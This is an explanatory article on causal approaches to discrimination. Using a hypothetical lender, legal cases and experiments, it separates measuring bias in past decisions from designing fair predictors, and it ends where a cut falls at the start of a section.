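# Measuring discrimination in an existing decision process versus building a fair predictor

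## Two tasks: measuring an existing process and building a new predictor

Lawyers and social scientists use "discrimination" to mean an unjustified difference in treatment based on a trait such as sex, ethnic origin or religion. *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) covers about fifty years of research on it in economics, law and statistics. Computer scientists started studying it later, as banks, employers and courts began to use software for parts of their decisions. Many of them now use causal methods to work out what produced a difference between groups as well as how large it is.

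Causal methods serve two tasks in this field. One is to measure whether, how and how much an existing decision process discriminates. The other is to build a new predictor, such as a credit score, that meets some fairness condition. Both use the same diagrams and much of the same algebra, so they are easy to confuse.

### One lender, three variables

For ten years, loan officers at a hypothetical lender have approved or refused applications. D is their decision, with D = 1 for an approval. Some borrowers repaid and some did not, and Y is that outcome, with Y = 1 for repayment. A consultant now proposes a credit score, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), a formula that estimates Y from the facts on an application. The protected attribute, A, is religion, where a1 stands for a religious minority whose members complain of unfair refusals and a0 stands for everyone else.

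Officers produce D, borrowers produce Y, and the consultant produces Ŷ. A regulator who wants to know whether the lender discriminates has to find out how D, the officers' past approvals, depended on religion, and the consultant's formula can't change the answer. A manager who wants a fair score has to design Ŷ and choose among many possible solutions. The manager needs to predict repayment, while the regulator uses it as evidence on whether the refusals had a sound business reason. That evidence is incomplete because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

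The answers can differ in either direction. Loan officers may have turned away creditworthy minority applicants even if the new score treats everyone fairly. A score that relies on postcodes could also mark down minority applicants even if no officer ever did. Many papers use Y for both the decision and the outcome, so the reader has to work out from context whether Y refers to the loan officers' decisions or the borrowers' outcomes.

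### A causal model of the lender

Suppose the officers approved 42% of minority applicants and 66% of the others. The total disparity, P(D=1 | a1) − P(D=1 | a0), is −24 percentage points. This figure describes the records but doesn't identify what produced the gap.

To go further, an analyst needs a causal model. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) uses Judea Pearl's framework, in which a model has three parts: observed variables, unobserved background factors with a probability distribution, and an equation for each observed variable that gives its value from other variables and the background factors. The lender's model needs two more observed variables, Z and W. Z is the region where an applicant grew up (1 for north, 0 for south), and half of the applicants come from each. The minority lives mostly in the north, and the northern branch has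 less money to lend, so Z is a common cause of religion and approval. W is steady income (1 for yes), an intermediate variable between religion and approval. Religion influences income because local employers prefer to hire from the majority, and income influences approval.

Code A as 1 for a1 and 0 for a0, and let each background factor U be a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the rest. The equations are:

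- A = 1 if U_A < 0.2 + 0.6Z
- W = 1 if U_W < 0.7 − 0.2A
- D = 1 if U_D < 0.4 + 0.4W − 0.1A − 0.1Z

Under the last equation, an applicant from the religious majority who grew up in the south and has a steady income has an 80% chance of approval. Not having a steady income lowers that chance by 40 percentage points. Belonging to the minority religion lowers it by 10 points, as does growing up in the north. U_D stands for everything else that influenced the officer's decision, such as a missing document or the officer's mood.

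The causal diagram keeps only the dependencies in these equations, with an arrow from each variable to every variable that depends on it: Z→A, Z→D, A→W, W→D and A→D. Drawing it takes much less knowledge than writing the equations, since two people can agree on every arrow while disagreeing about the coefficients.

An *intervention* replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. Pearl writes do(A = a1) for setting everyone's religion to a1. In the lender's model, the approval rate is 45% under do(A = a1) and 63% under do(A = a0), a difference of −18 points. The raw disparity was −24 points. The other six points come from region, because 80% of actual minority applicants grew up in the north, against 20% of the others, and an intervention on religion leaves everyone's region unchanged. A randomised trial intervenes physically, since the experimenter assigns A and so cuts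 its link with Z. Nobody can assign religion, and people dispute whether it makes sense to speak of setting a trait like religion or race.

A *counterfactual* concerns one case. For example, suppose the lender refused a minority applicant from the north who had no steady income, and we want to know whether it would have approved her had she belonged to the majority. We first use her actual history to narrow down her background factors. She has no steady income, so her U_W is at least 0.5. The lender refused her when her chance of approval was 20%, so her U_D is at least 0.2. We then set A to 0 and rerun the equations with the same factors. She would have had a steady income if her U_W were below 0.7, which has a probability of 40% given that it is at least 0.5. Her chance of approval would have been 62.5% with that income and 12.5% without it. The probability that the lender would have approved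 her is therefore 32.5%.

That last number depends on equations that data cannot confirm. Loftus and colleagues show this with a small example, adapted here to a second lender. An officer tosses a hidden coin for each applicant. On heads, the officer approves applicants from the religious minority and refuses everyone else. On tails, the officer does the reverse. Both groups have a 50% approval rate, and would still have it under any intervention on religion. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision had her religion been different. Group figures, even from a perfect experiment, could not distinguish this lender from one whose officers toss a coin and ignore religion.

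The −24 points, the −18 points and the 32.5% are three different *estimands* (an estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate). All three describe the officers, not the proposed score.

### "Prediction" and "explanation"

By 2018 several research groups had put forward causal definitions of fairness, and Loftus and colleagues sorted them along three dimensions.

One dimension is whether the effect is measured for individuals or for groups. Estimating group effects requires weaker assumptions, because the analyst doesn't have to assume how two outcomes are related when nobody can observe both for the same person. But people commonly think of fairness as owed to individuals, and the example of the coin-tossing lender shows that a group measure can miss unfairness to them.

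The analyst must also choose whether to write out the structural equations or leave them implicit. Leaving them implicit means assuming only the arrows in the causal graph and some independence conditions. Loftus and colleagues see the appeal of this, but note that the effect of interest often cannot be computed from the data, and that a predictor that respects such constraints may have to discard useful information. They think even imperfect explicit equations are worth having if the hidden factors have a clear meaning in the field, because critics can then challenge the assumptions and later studies may measure the factors.

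The paper covers the remaining dimension, "prediction vs. explanation", in one sentence, which says that an analyst may want to measure how an existing process discriminates rather than build a new predictor. The paper does not develop this point, though it goes on to discuss the level of the effect and the treatment of equations separately.

Loftus and colleagues classify their own proposal, counterfactual fairness, as individual, explicit and aimed at prediction. It requires that a person's score would have been the same had their protected attribute been different. A 2018 paper by Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim addresses the other task, measurement, by splitting an observed disparity into the parts that different causal paths contribute. Loftus and colleagues note that it contains no particular way of building a fair predictor and call its aim "important and complementary".

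The two tasks call for different handling of the equations. When Loftus and colleagues build a predictor, they deliberately don't use the equation that generates Y. In one version of their method, they replace Y in the diagram with Ŷ, draw arrows into it from the other variables, and then choose a formula that blocks the influences they consider unfair. They can do this because the designer of a score writes its equation. A regulator can't do the same with D, because the regulator is trying to discover the officers' equation, and replacing it would discard the evidence.

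The two camps disagree about cases where religion has no effect on a score and the two are linked only through region (A ← Z → Ŷ). Zhang and Bareinboim would call the resulting gap a type of "spurious" discrimination. Loftus and colleagues would not call the score unfair, since religion does not cause it, and they answer that anyone who objects should treat region as another protected attribute. That answer works for a designer, who can add region to the list and change the formula. It is less useful to the regulator, because six of the lender's 24 points run through region and an account of the disparity that omits them is incomplete, however a court would later treat them.

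The best-known example in the field concerns only measurement. In 1973 the University of California at Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied for graduate study. Departments made the decisions, and each admitted men and women at roughly equal rates, but women applied more often to the most selective departments. The dispute involves an attribute (sex), an intermediate variable (department) and a decision, but no Ŷ, and nobody was proposing a new admissions formula. Loftus and colleagues use the case to show how much causal judgement goes into a seemingly neutral adjustment. Comparing men and women within departments treats the path through choice of department as fair, but the statisticians who first analysed the figures, Peter Bickel and colleagues, attributed that choice to women's socialisation and education.

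Loftus and colleagues think cutting the links between A and a prediction avoids some unfairness, but the links between A and what actually happens to people remain. They do not claim that better predictors would remove these links, and they offer no model of how fair predictions would do so.

### Discovery and prevention in data mining

Data mining, the automated search for patterns in large sets of records, had a similar distinction ten years earlier. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied rules that link membership of a protected group to a bad decision. They also showed that deleting the protected attribute from the data does not rule out discrimination when other background knowledge is available.

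*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) defines the problem of finding discrimination in historical decision records. A discovery procedure takes a set of these records, a list of groups that may suffer discrimination, and a criterion of unlawful discrimination. It returns every pair of a context and a group for which the criterion holds. A context is a subset of the records, such as applicants who want to buy a used car. The search has to cover many contexts because discrimination can be limited to a few of them. For example, a bank might treat women fairly overall and still make car loans very hard to get for older women.

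Their criterion is a ratio that they call *extended lift*. For a group a1 in a context b, and with D = 0 for a refusal, it is

P(D=0 | a1, b) / P(D=0 | b).

In one example, 25% of people in New York City receive a bad credit rating, but 75% of black people there do. The ratio of these two rates, called the extended lift, is 3. The analyst sets a threshold, α, and the procedure flags every rule whose extended lift is at least α.

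The same method can work on records that omit race. Suppose 95% of the residents of one neighbourhood receive the bad rating, and census figures show that 80% of them are black. Even if all of the remaining 5% are black, 75 of every 80 black residents, or 94%, received the bad rating, which is about 3.7 times the rate for the city. Ruggieri and colleagues call this *indirect* discovery. Their "direct" and "indirect" refer to whether the group appears in the rules that the analyst extracts, not to the direct and indirect paths of a causal diagram.

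Ruggieri and colleagues tried the method on a public file of 1,000 German bank customers, each with a good or bad credit class. One rule they found was that older women who were not single and wanted credit for a used car received the bad class about six times as often as used-car applicants in general. The rule had a support of 0.3%, or three people. When the search admitted rules that rare, it produced about 20 million that mention a protected group, so some large ratios will arise by chance. The results also depend on what the credit class records. Ruggieri and colleagues treat it as something the bank assigned, which makes it a D. If it recorded who later defaulted, it would be a Y, and the same ratios would describe repayment.

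Extended lift is not based on a causal model, so it can exceed 1 even when decision-makers ignore the protected attribute. The invented lender's officers refused 58% of minority applicants and 46% of all applicants, a ratio of 1.26. Without religion in the officers' equation, the ratio is still 1.17, because income and region still differ between the groups. An investigator can use a high ratio to decide where to look, but it does not establish what the officers did.

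In *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009) worked on both discovering and preventing discrimination. They measured discrimination in past records, with tests of statistical significance, and searched for it in classifiers (programs that sort cases into classes) that had learned from biased decisions. They also "sanitised" such classifiers by correcting the confidence of the offending rules. Other researchers altered the training records before a program learned from them, or changed the learning algorithm itself. All of these repairs change the rule for future cases but not the past decisions. From their opening lines, Romei and Ruggieri distinguish assessing the presence, extent and trend of discrimination from preventing it.

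### Detection, fair prediction and fair decision-making

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, give the division its most formal statement, and they make it three tasks.

*Bias detection and quantification* starts from past decisions. The analyst looks for a measure M that turns the observed distribution of the data into a number, where zero would usually suggest that some form of discrimination is absent. Detection uses a statistical test to reach a yes or no answer, while quantification gives separate numbers for the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a disparity. In both cases the analyst has only the data and a diagram, never the true equations, so the choice of measure matters. Plečko and Bareinboim call a measure *admissible* for a causal mechanism if it is always zero when that mechanism is absent. The total disparity is not admissible for direct discrimination.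 If religion were removed from the officers' equation, the lender would approve 52% of the minority and 66% of the others, so a disparity of −14 points would remain without any direct discrimination.

*Fair prediction* is an optimisation problem. The designer seeks a new distribution P* that maximises some utility, such as accuracy, while keeping |M(P*)| below a small tolerance ε. The measure M, which was the result of the first task, is used here as a constraint.

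*Fair decision-making* concerns change over time. A policy π changes the population it acts on, so that P_{t+1} = π(P_t), and the question is how M changes from one period to the next. Affirmative action is an example. Plečko and Bareinboim leave this task to future work. They present the three tasks in order of difficulty, because fair prediction usually needs a measure from the detection task, and fair decision-making often needs both a measure and a predictor.

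Prediction should be separated from decision-making because a decision rule can turn a small disparity in predictions into a large disparity in outcomes. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) observe that much of the literature concentrates on fair prediction and neglects what people then do with the predictions. Their example is an employer that hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones. It trains a predictor on those past decisions, with sex as the only input. The best probability estimates are 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the firm then applies a cut-off at one half, the system rejects all the women and accepts all the men. The disparity grows from two percentage points in D to a hundred in the automated decision. Real systems have more inputs and would seldom produce such an extreme result. In this example, though, neither measuring the old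 process nor examining the predicted probabilities alone would have revealed the size of the disparity in the new decisions.

### What goes in, what comes out, what counts as success

The invented regulator and manager would fill in the following table differently at every line.

| | Measuring task | Building task |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Records of A, D and what the decision-maker knew, or an experiment on the decision-maker; causal assumptions; a chosen estimand | Records of A, of applicants' characteristics and of Y (sometimes D in its place); a fairness condition; a measure of accuracy or utility |
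| Output | One or more numbers about the existing process, with their uncertainty | A rule that gives Ŷ for new cases |
| Success | The estimate is close to the true value of the estimand, whatever that value is | The rule meets the condition within a tolerance and predicts well |

The tasks differ most in the last line. A designer tries to bring the measure of unfairness close to zero. A regulator should not want any particular value, since a study that correctly finds ten points of direct discrimination succeeds as well as one that correctly finds none. If the lender adopts the consultant's score and approves everyone above some cut-off, the resulting decisions are a new D, which the regulator can measure as she measured the officers' decisions.

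## Deciding what to measure: the legal question and the meaning of "effect of race"

A regulator has to choose an estimand before she chooses a method. Suppose she regresses the loan officers' approvals on religion, income and region. The coefficient on religion will be about −10 percentage points. If she leaves income out, it will be about −18. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, and an analyst who starts from the regression may never notice that she has chosen between them.

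The law narrows the choice, since an investigator usually wants to know whether somebody broke a particular rule.

### Treatment, impact and business necessity

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. The leading modern opinion on disparate impact is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), a case about where Texas put subsidised housing. To prove disparate treatment, a plaintiff must show that the defendant "had a discriminatory intent or motive". A plaintiff can claim disparate impact without proving a motive, by challenging a practice that disproportionately harms a minority and has no legitimate rationale.

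Impact claims go back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required manual labourers to have a high school diploma and satisfactory scores on two intelligence tests. The plaintiffs did not contest a finding that it had no racially discriminatory purpose. They won anyway, because the company could not show that diplomas or test scores were related to how well people did the work. Showing that would have given it a defence, which lawyers call business necessity.

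Treatment claims depend on the meaning of the words "because of". Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main employment statute, forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race", religion or sex, among other traits. Courts commonly read "because of" as a *but-for* test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. An outcome can have several but-for causes.

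Under the lender's equations, a minority applicant from the north with a steady income had a 60% chance of approval, so the officers refused her if her background factor U_D was 0.6 or more. If it was 0.65, they would have approved her had she belonged to the majority or come from the south, since either change would have raised her chance to 70%. Her religion and region were therefore both but-for causes of the refusal. If U_D was 0.75, changing her religion alone would have made no difference, so a claim of religious discrimination would fail the but-for test even though her religion counted against her. Congress addressed such cases in employment law in 1991 by allowing plaintiffs to show that a protected characteristic was "a motivating factor".

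Both tests concern past decisions, so a treatment claim calls for measurement and doesn't require designing a new rule. A measured effect of religion doesn't prove a motive, but a court may infer one from it.

An impact claim is more demanding. Under housing regulations that the U.S. Supreme Court described in 2015, the plaintiff must first prove that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial and legitimate interest. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

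Disparate-impact law involves both measuring and building. The plaintiff's opening case is a measuring task. To answer it, the lender would need evidence about Y, such as evidence that people with a steady income repay more often. Proving that a better practice exists is a building task, because someone has to construct the alternative and show that it works. The consultant's credit score could be evidence of a better practice if it predicted repayment as well as the officers' criteria did and approved more minority applicants.

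Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, put business necessity into a causal model. They imagine a regulator who has to certify a bank's lending software. The bank may ask her to treat some inputs, such as salary, as "allowed", meaning that decisions can depend on them even though they are correlated with a protected attribute. The software passes if changing the protected attribute never changes the decision when the allowed variables are held fixed. They expect a bank to defend each allowed variable as it would defend a practice with a disparate impact, and they don't think this will be easy. In one of their examples, a state government prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because such recruits have done best in the past, at the expense of black applicants. The causal model can't determine whether university rank should be allowed.

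### The causal showing behind a statistical gap

A statistical gap alone is not enough for a disparate-impact claim. In the Texas case, a nonprofit accused the state's housing department of concentrating low-income housing in black inner-city areas. Between 1999 and 2008, the department had approved tax credits for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, compared with 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but that a plaintiff who relies on a statistical gap must identify a "policy or policies causing that disparity". Justice Kennedy called this a "robust causality requirement" and wrote that it protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". He added that a single decision about where to build might not count as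 a policy, and that the trial court should dismiss the case if federal law left the department little discretion.

Under this standard, the lender's critics could not rely on the total disparity of −24 points alone and would have to divide it by source. Ten of the points come from how the officers treat religion. Another eight, or 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.5), come from the weight the officers give to steady income, and six come from the northern branch's smaller budget. In an impact claim, the critics could name either the income criterion or the way the lender divides money between branches as the policy.

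The income criterion is a but-for cause of its eight points, because the gap would be eight points smaller without it. The lender will reply, also correctly, that local employers created the difference in incomes. The eight points are the lender's weight on income multiplied by the income gap between the groups, so they vanish if either is zero. Either side can cite Kennedy's phrase about disparities that defendants "did not create".

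The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, has taken the stricter view. According to *Discriminatory Effect* in the Pro Bono Desk Manual, a guide for volunteer lawyers, the court requires proof that a change in how the defendant enforced a policy caused the disparity, or that the policy made the minority the dominant group among the people affected. In 2019 the court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Dallas-area landlords who refused tenants with housing vouchers (Justia, *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co*, 2019). The lender's income criterion would probably survive this test, because the income gap existed before any officer reviewed an application. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, objects that this kind of analysis is "devoid of history" and ignores how past segregation produces present gaps. An analyst can't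 settle the dispute, but can report how much of the disparity would remain if the lender dropped the criterion.

### Changes to US rules in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact since April 2025, when Executive Order 14281 made it policy to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money, effective 10 December 2025. It reasoned that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination, and that liability for unintended gaps pushes organisations to consider race to avoid them. Private plaintiffs could not bring these claims in the government's place, because the Supreme Court had held in 2001 that they had no right to sue under those regulations. The U.S. Department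 of Transportation (2026) made the same change to its Title VI rules in June 2026.

The most important change for lenders came on 22 April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, also states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The bureau had never taken that position before, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a briefing by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The briefing also reports roughly 64,500 public comments, most of them opposed, and an effective date of 21 July 2026. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).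 Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit.

In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to remove its disparate-impact regulations and leave the interpretation of the Fair Housing Act to the courts (HUD, 2026). In a later notice, HUD proposed to remove disparate impact from its Title VI regulations too.

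An agency can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so impact claims survive under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. Fourteen state attorneys general also declared on 17 September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rules since late 2025. Mortgage lenders are challenging them in court, and their lawyers call them the "most expansive and aggressive" in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

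The same lender can therefore face different legal questions from a regulator and a plaintiff. A federal examiner applying the amended Regulation B will look for the ten points that come from religion itself, which only requires measurement. If the loans are mortgages, a plaintiff under the Fair Housing Act can also pursue the eight points that come from income, and may need to design a better criterion to win.

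### European law

EU law recognises both kinds of claim under other names. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than one treats or would treat somebody else in a comparable situation. The word "would" allows a hypothetical comparison, so a claimant need not find a real person who fared better. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral criterion or practice puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Both claims call for measurement, but indirect discrimination usually also calls for some design work, because a practice is hardly necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim. A second directive from the same year covers religion, but only in employment.

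The AI Act mostly concerns design. As adopted in 2024, it classes most software that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The Act sets no numerical fairness condition. It brings in measurement indirectly, because a provider that trains a score on the officers' past approvals can hardly examine that data for bias without asking how the officers decided.

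### Average effects and individual decisions

Title VII protects individuals, and a but-for test also applies to individuals, while a disparate impact claim concerns a group. An average effect can therefore be the wrong estimand for an individual claim. For the coin-tossing lender, adapted from Loftus and colleagues, the decision D equals the applicant's religion A for half of the applicants and 1 − A for the rest. The average effect of religion is ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0, although changing any applicant's religion would reverse the decision.

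The gap between average and individual effects can be large in ordinary cases too. In the original lender's model, 45% of applicants would get a loan if everyone belonged to the minority and 63% if everyone belonged to the majority. Let h be the share of applicants whom the lender would refuse as members of the minority and approve as members of the majority, and let g be the share for whom the reverse holds. The two percentages determine that h − g = 18 points, but they don't determine h or g separately. The lender would refuse 55% of applicants if all belonged to the minority, so h could be anything from 18% to 55%, with g correspondingly between 0% and 37%. The share of applicants whose outcome depends on religion, h + g, could therefore be as low as 18% or as high as 92%.

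The lender's equations give exactly 18% because, in them, belonging to the minority never helps anyone, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity. It may be reasonable for an office known to be hostile to one group, but the two percentages aren't enough to confirm it.

Comparing applicants with similar characteristics doesn't solve the problem if religion influences those characteristics. Loftus and colleagues object that such a comparison is between different groups of people. If everyone belonged to the majority, 70% of applicants would have a steady income, compared with 50% if everyone belonged to the minority. So a fifth of all applicants would be in the steady-income group only if they belonged to the majority.

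Sometimes the records include what causes the opposite effects. If half of the officers favour the minority and half favour the majority, each officer's approval rates by race will show both patterns, provided that the officers see similar applicants. The coin-tossing lender escapes detection only because nobody recorded the results of the tosses.

Software makes the individual question easier to answer. Chockler and Halpern want a system to be fair to each applicant rather than on average, so they require identical decisions where most other definitions require equal probabilities. A regulator with access to the program can submit the same application twice, changing only the religion, and compare the results. She can't do that with an officer, who would remember the first application. In the worst case, the number of combinations to check grows very fast with the number of variables, but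 Chockler and Halpern expect the checking to be manageable in practice.

Chockler and Halpern also point out a way to get round the test. Suppose the program takes from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Changing the religion on the form does not change that input, so software that penalises people for their holidays would pass. They propose checking separately whether the inputs that the regulator has not allowed carry information about religion. Their example also raises the harder problem of what else should change when religion changes.

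### Holding all else equal

Economists usually answer that nothing else should change. In 1998, James Heckman defined discrimination as the effect of varying a person's race while keeping everything else constant. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt 2026) shows how firmly this idea is built into the design of experiments. In 1993, Heckman and Peter Siegelman discussed a study in which Hispanic and Anglo testers applied for the same jobs. They considered a Hispanic accent separable from being Hispanic, and wanted to hold it fixed to isolate discrimination against "Hispanics per se".

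Heckman's definition suits a but-for test because both change one thing at a time, but nobody can assign race any more than they can assign religion. In 2011 James Greiner and Donald Rubin addressed this problem by defining the treatment as the decision-maker's perception of the applicant's race rather than the race itself. In the version that Leavitt adopts, a decision-maker could encounter either of two people, one black and one white, and the effect is the difference between how she would respond to each.

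Measuring the effect from the moment the officer reads the file makes it easier to define but also narrower. Local employers had already turned minority workers away by then, so the workers' lower incomes are taken as given, and the lender's critics can't count them as effects of religion on the applicant. An investigator who wants to include that harm has to measure from an earlier stage of the process.

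In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements such as name, neighbourhood and way of speaking. An experimenter can vary one element and hold the others fixed, which is practical and is how most experiments on discrimination work. But the separate effects need not add up to the effect of the whole bundle. An officer might overlook an unusual name or a poor postcode on its own, yet react when the two appear together.

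### The objection that associated traits are part of race

Several critics think the all-else-equal comparison rests on a misunderstanding of race. Lily Hu (2023) uses "thick constructivist" for the view that a racial category consists of membership together with the traits that membership makes more likely in a given society. On this view, holding those traits fixed removes part of what race is.

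Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2025) consider a prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone. The file records where the police made the arrest and the person's prior record. An all-else-equal study might compare a black and a white arrestee, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. There the black arrestee is "expected" and the white one "unexpected", so the two files differ in more than race. Kohler-Hausmann concluded in 2019 that "racial discrimination cannot be defined as the treatment effect of race".

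A French experiment from 2010, which Leavitt discusses, raises the same difficulty for religion. Claire Adida and colleagues sent employers applications from people of Senegalese origin and varied only whether the applicant seemed Muslim or Christian. Fewer employers responded positively to the Muslim applicant. But the French debate is about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and neither group appeared in the study.

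The critics are right that such a result can describe unusual people. It may understate what typical members of a group face, or pick up a reaction to the mismatch itself. But their case for giving up causal effects altogether is weaker. A court in a treatment case needs to know whether this prosecutor would have charged this man, with this record, if he had been white, and that question makes sense even if few white men are arrested in Brownsville. Also, if every trait that differs between groups is part of race, an employer can never justify a criterion by pointing to the job. Somebody has to decide which traits count as part of race, and the critics accept that this takes moral judgement.

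### One randomisation, many effects

Leavitt replies that both sides wrongly assume a causal effect must hold all else equal. Let i stand for one decision-maker facing one file, and let D_i(a, v) be the decision she would make if the file showed race a and other traits v. Any comparison between D_i(a1, v) and D_i(a0, v′) is a well-defined causal effect, even if v and v′ differ. A white man arrested in Brownsville is atypical of his racial category but still belongs to it, because membership depends on actual or presumed descent, not neighbourhood.

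An estimand averages these comparisons with some set of weights. At one end of the family is the all-else-equal effect:

average over i of Σ_v [D_i(a1, v) − D_i(a0, v)] ρ(v)

Here ρ is a single set of weights on the traits, which both races share. At the other end is the within-race effect:

average over i of [Σ_v D_i(a1, v) q1(v) − Σ_v D_i(a0, v) q0(v)]

Here q1 and q0 are each group's own weights, for example the actual mix of neighbourhoods and prior records among black and white arrestees. Mixed effects hold some traits fixed and let others vary with race.

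One experiment can estimate all of these estimands. Suppose a researcher gives files to prosecutors at random, and a file is more likely to show a black arrestee if it also shows a poor neighbourhood and a long record. Leavitt argues that race and record are not confounded here as long as every prosecutor has the same odds of receiving each kind of file, though many researchers would say they are. The average decision for each combination of race and traits is then unbiased, and the researcher can weight those averages afterwards to suit each estimand, provided that every combination given weight occurs in the experiment. Confounding would arise if prosecutors in heavily policed districts received more of the black arrestees' files and were also quicker to charge.

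In practice, researchers often accept whatever estimand their design produces. A review that Leavitt cites found that 88% of articles using conjoint experiments, which vary many traits of a profile at once, gave all values of each trait the same probability. Fewer than 4% offered a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text.

### The candidate experiment

Leavitt tests the framework on a 2024 experiment by Marques Zárate and colleagues. Hispanic adults in the United States listened to a campaign speech by a fictional state representative, who was either Josh Martin, described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded every version. Listeners rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1.

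Leavitt based the weights on the Spanish-language advertisements of real candidates for the US House between 2010 and 2018. The table shows the average ratings in the two Spanish conditions and the share of real candidates who used each accent.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Rating of Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
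| Share of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |

Within each accent the two candidates did about equally well, so the all-else-equal effect is −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.03. The within-race effect weights each candidate's results by how often candidates from his group campaign in each accent. That gives 0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62 = 0.60 for the Hispanic candidate and 0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63 = 0.50 for the Anglo one. The difference is 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.15. Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters prefer a Hispanic candidate if he speaks as Hispanic candidates usually do.

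All of the 0.10 comes from accent, so listeners who cared nothing about ethnicity and simply liked native Spanish would also have produced it. Whether that counts as an ethnic preference depends on whether language is part of being Hispanic, which we can't tell from the data. Leavitt acknowledges this and suggests that researchers either report several members of the family or defend the one they pick.

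The contrast is also limited to the two Spanish conditions. When the speech was in English, listeners preferred the Hispanic candidate even though only the name and label differed. Leavitt estimated that effect by dividing the change in ratings by the 0.86 change in the share of listeners who took the candidate for Hispanic. The result, 0.14, applies to people whose perception the name and label shifted. It assumes that, for everyone else, the name did not change other impressions of the candidate either. Even then, the name may have signaled more than ethnicity, since people in a separate survey rated "Josué" as more foreign and more working-class than typical white names.

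In the Spanish conditions this effect was indistinguishable from zero, partly because listeners judged ethnicity from how the candidate spoke. When the Anglo candidate spoke native Spanish, 35% of listeners took him for Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke English. An experimenter who changes a name therefore can't be sure which effect of ethnicity they will measure, because listeners decide what the name implies.

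### The lender's figures under each definition

The choice has the same consequences for a real process. Suppose the lender's northern branch handles all applications from the north, so region affects which officers see a file. The table shows the difference in approval rates between the minority and the majority, in percentage points, for the officers as they are and for officers who ignore religion.

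| Comparison | Officers as they are | Officers who ignore religion |
|---|---|---|
| Same officers, same income, different religion | −10 | 0 |
| Same officers, each group with its own mix of incomes | −18 | −8 |
| Raw approval rates | −24 | −14 |

The top row is the all-else-equal effect and the middle row is the within-group effect. The gap in raw rates is a further six points larger because minority files go mostly to the branch with less money. Those six points are confounding even by Leavitt's narrow definition, so no effect in the family includes them.

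The column on the right matters most to a regulator with a treatment claim. Officers who never consider religion still show a within-group effect of −8, so a within-group effect alone can't establish that they treated anybody differently because of religion. It is better suited to an impact claim, where the eight points measure the harm done by the income criterion, which the lender has to justify. If a court accepts income as a business necessity, the regulator should hold it fixed and report −10. If not, she can let it vary and report −18. Some health researchers already make this kind of choice explicitly. Following a 2002 definition from the US Institute of Medicine, they hold patients' health fixed but let income differ when they compare the care that racial groups receive, because illness, unlike poverty, justifies a difference in treatment.

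The two ends of the family also need different evidence. An all-else-equal estimate depends on cases where the groups overlap, such as white arrestees from Brownsville, and the records may contain very few of these. A within-group estimate can use the common cases in each group, but the analyst has to know how traits combine within each group and decide which traits belong in v. Both estimates are easier to make when a researcher writes the files and assigns them at random.

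## Experiments on the decision-maker

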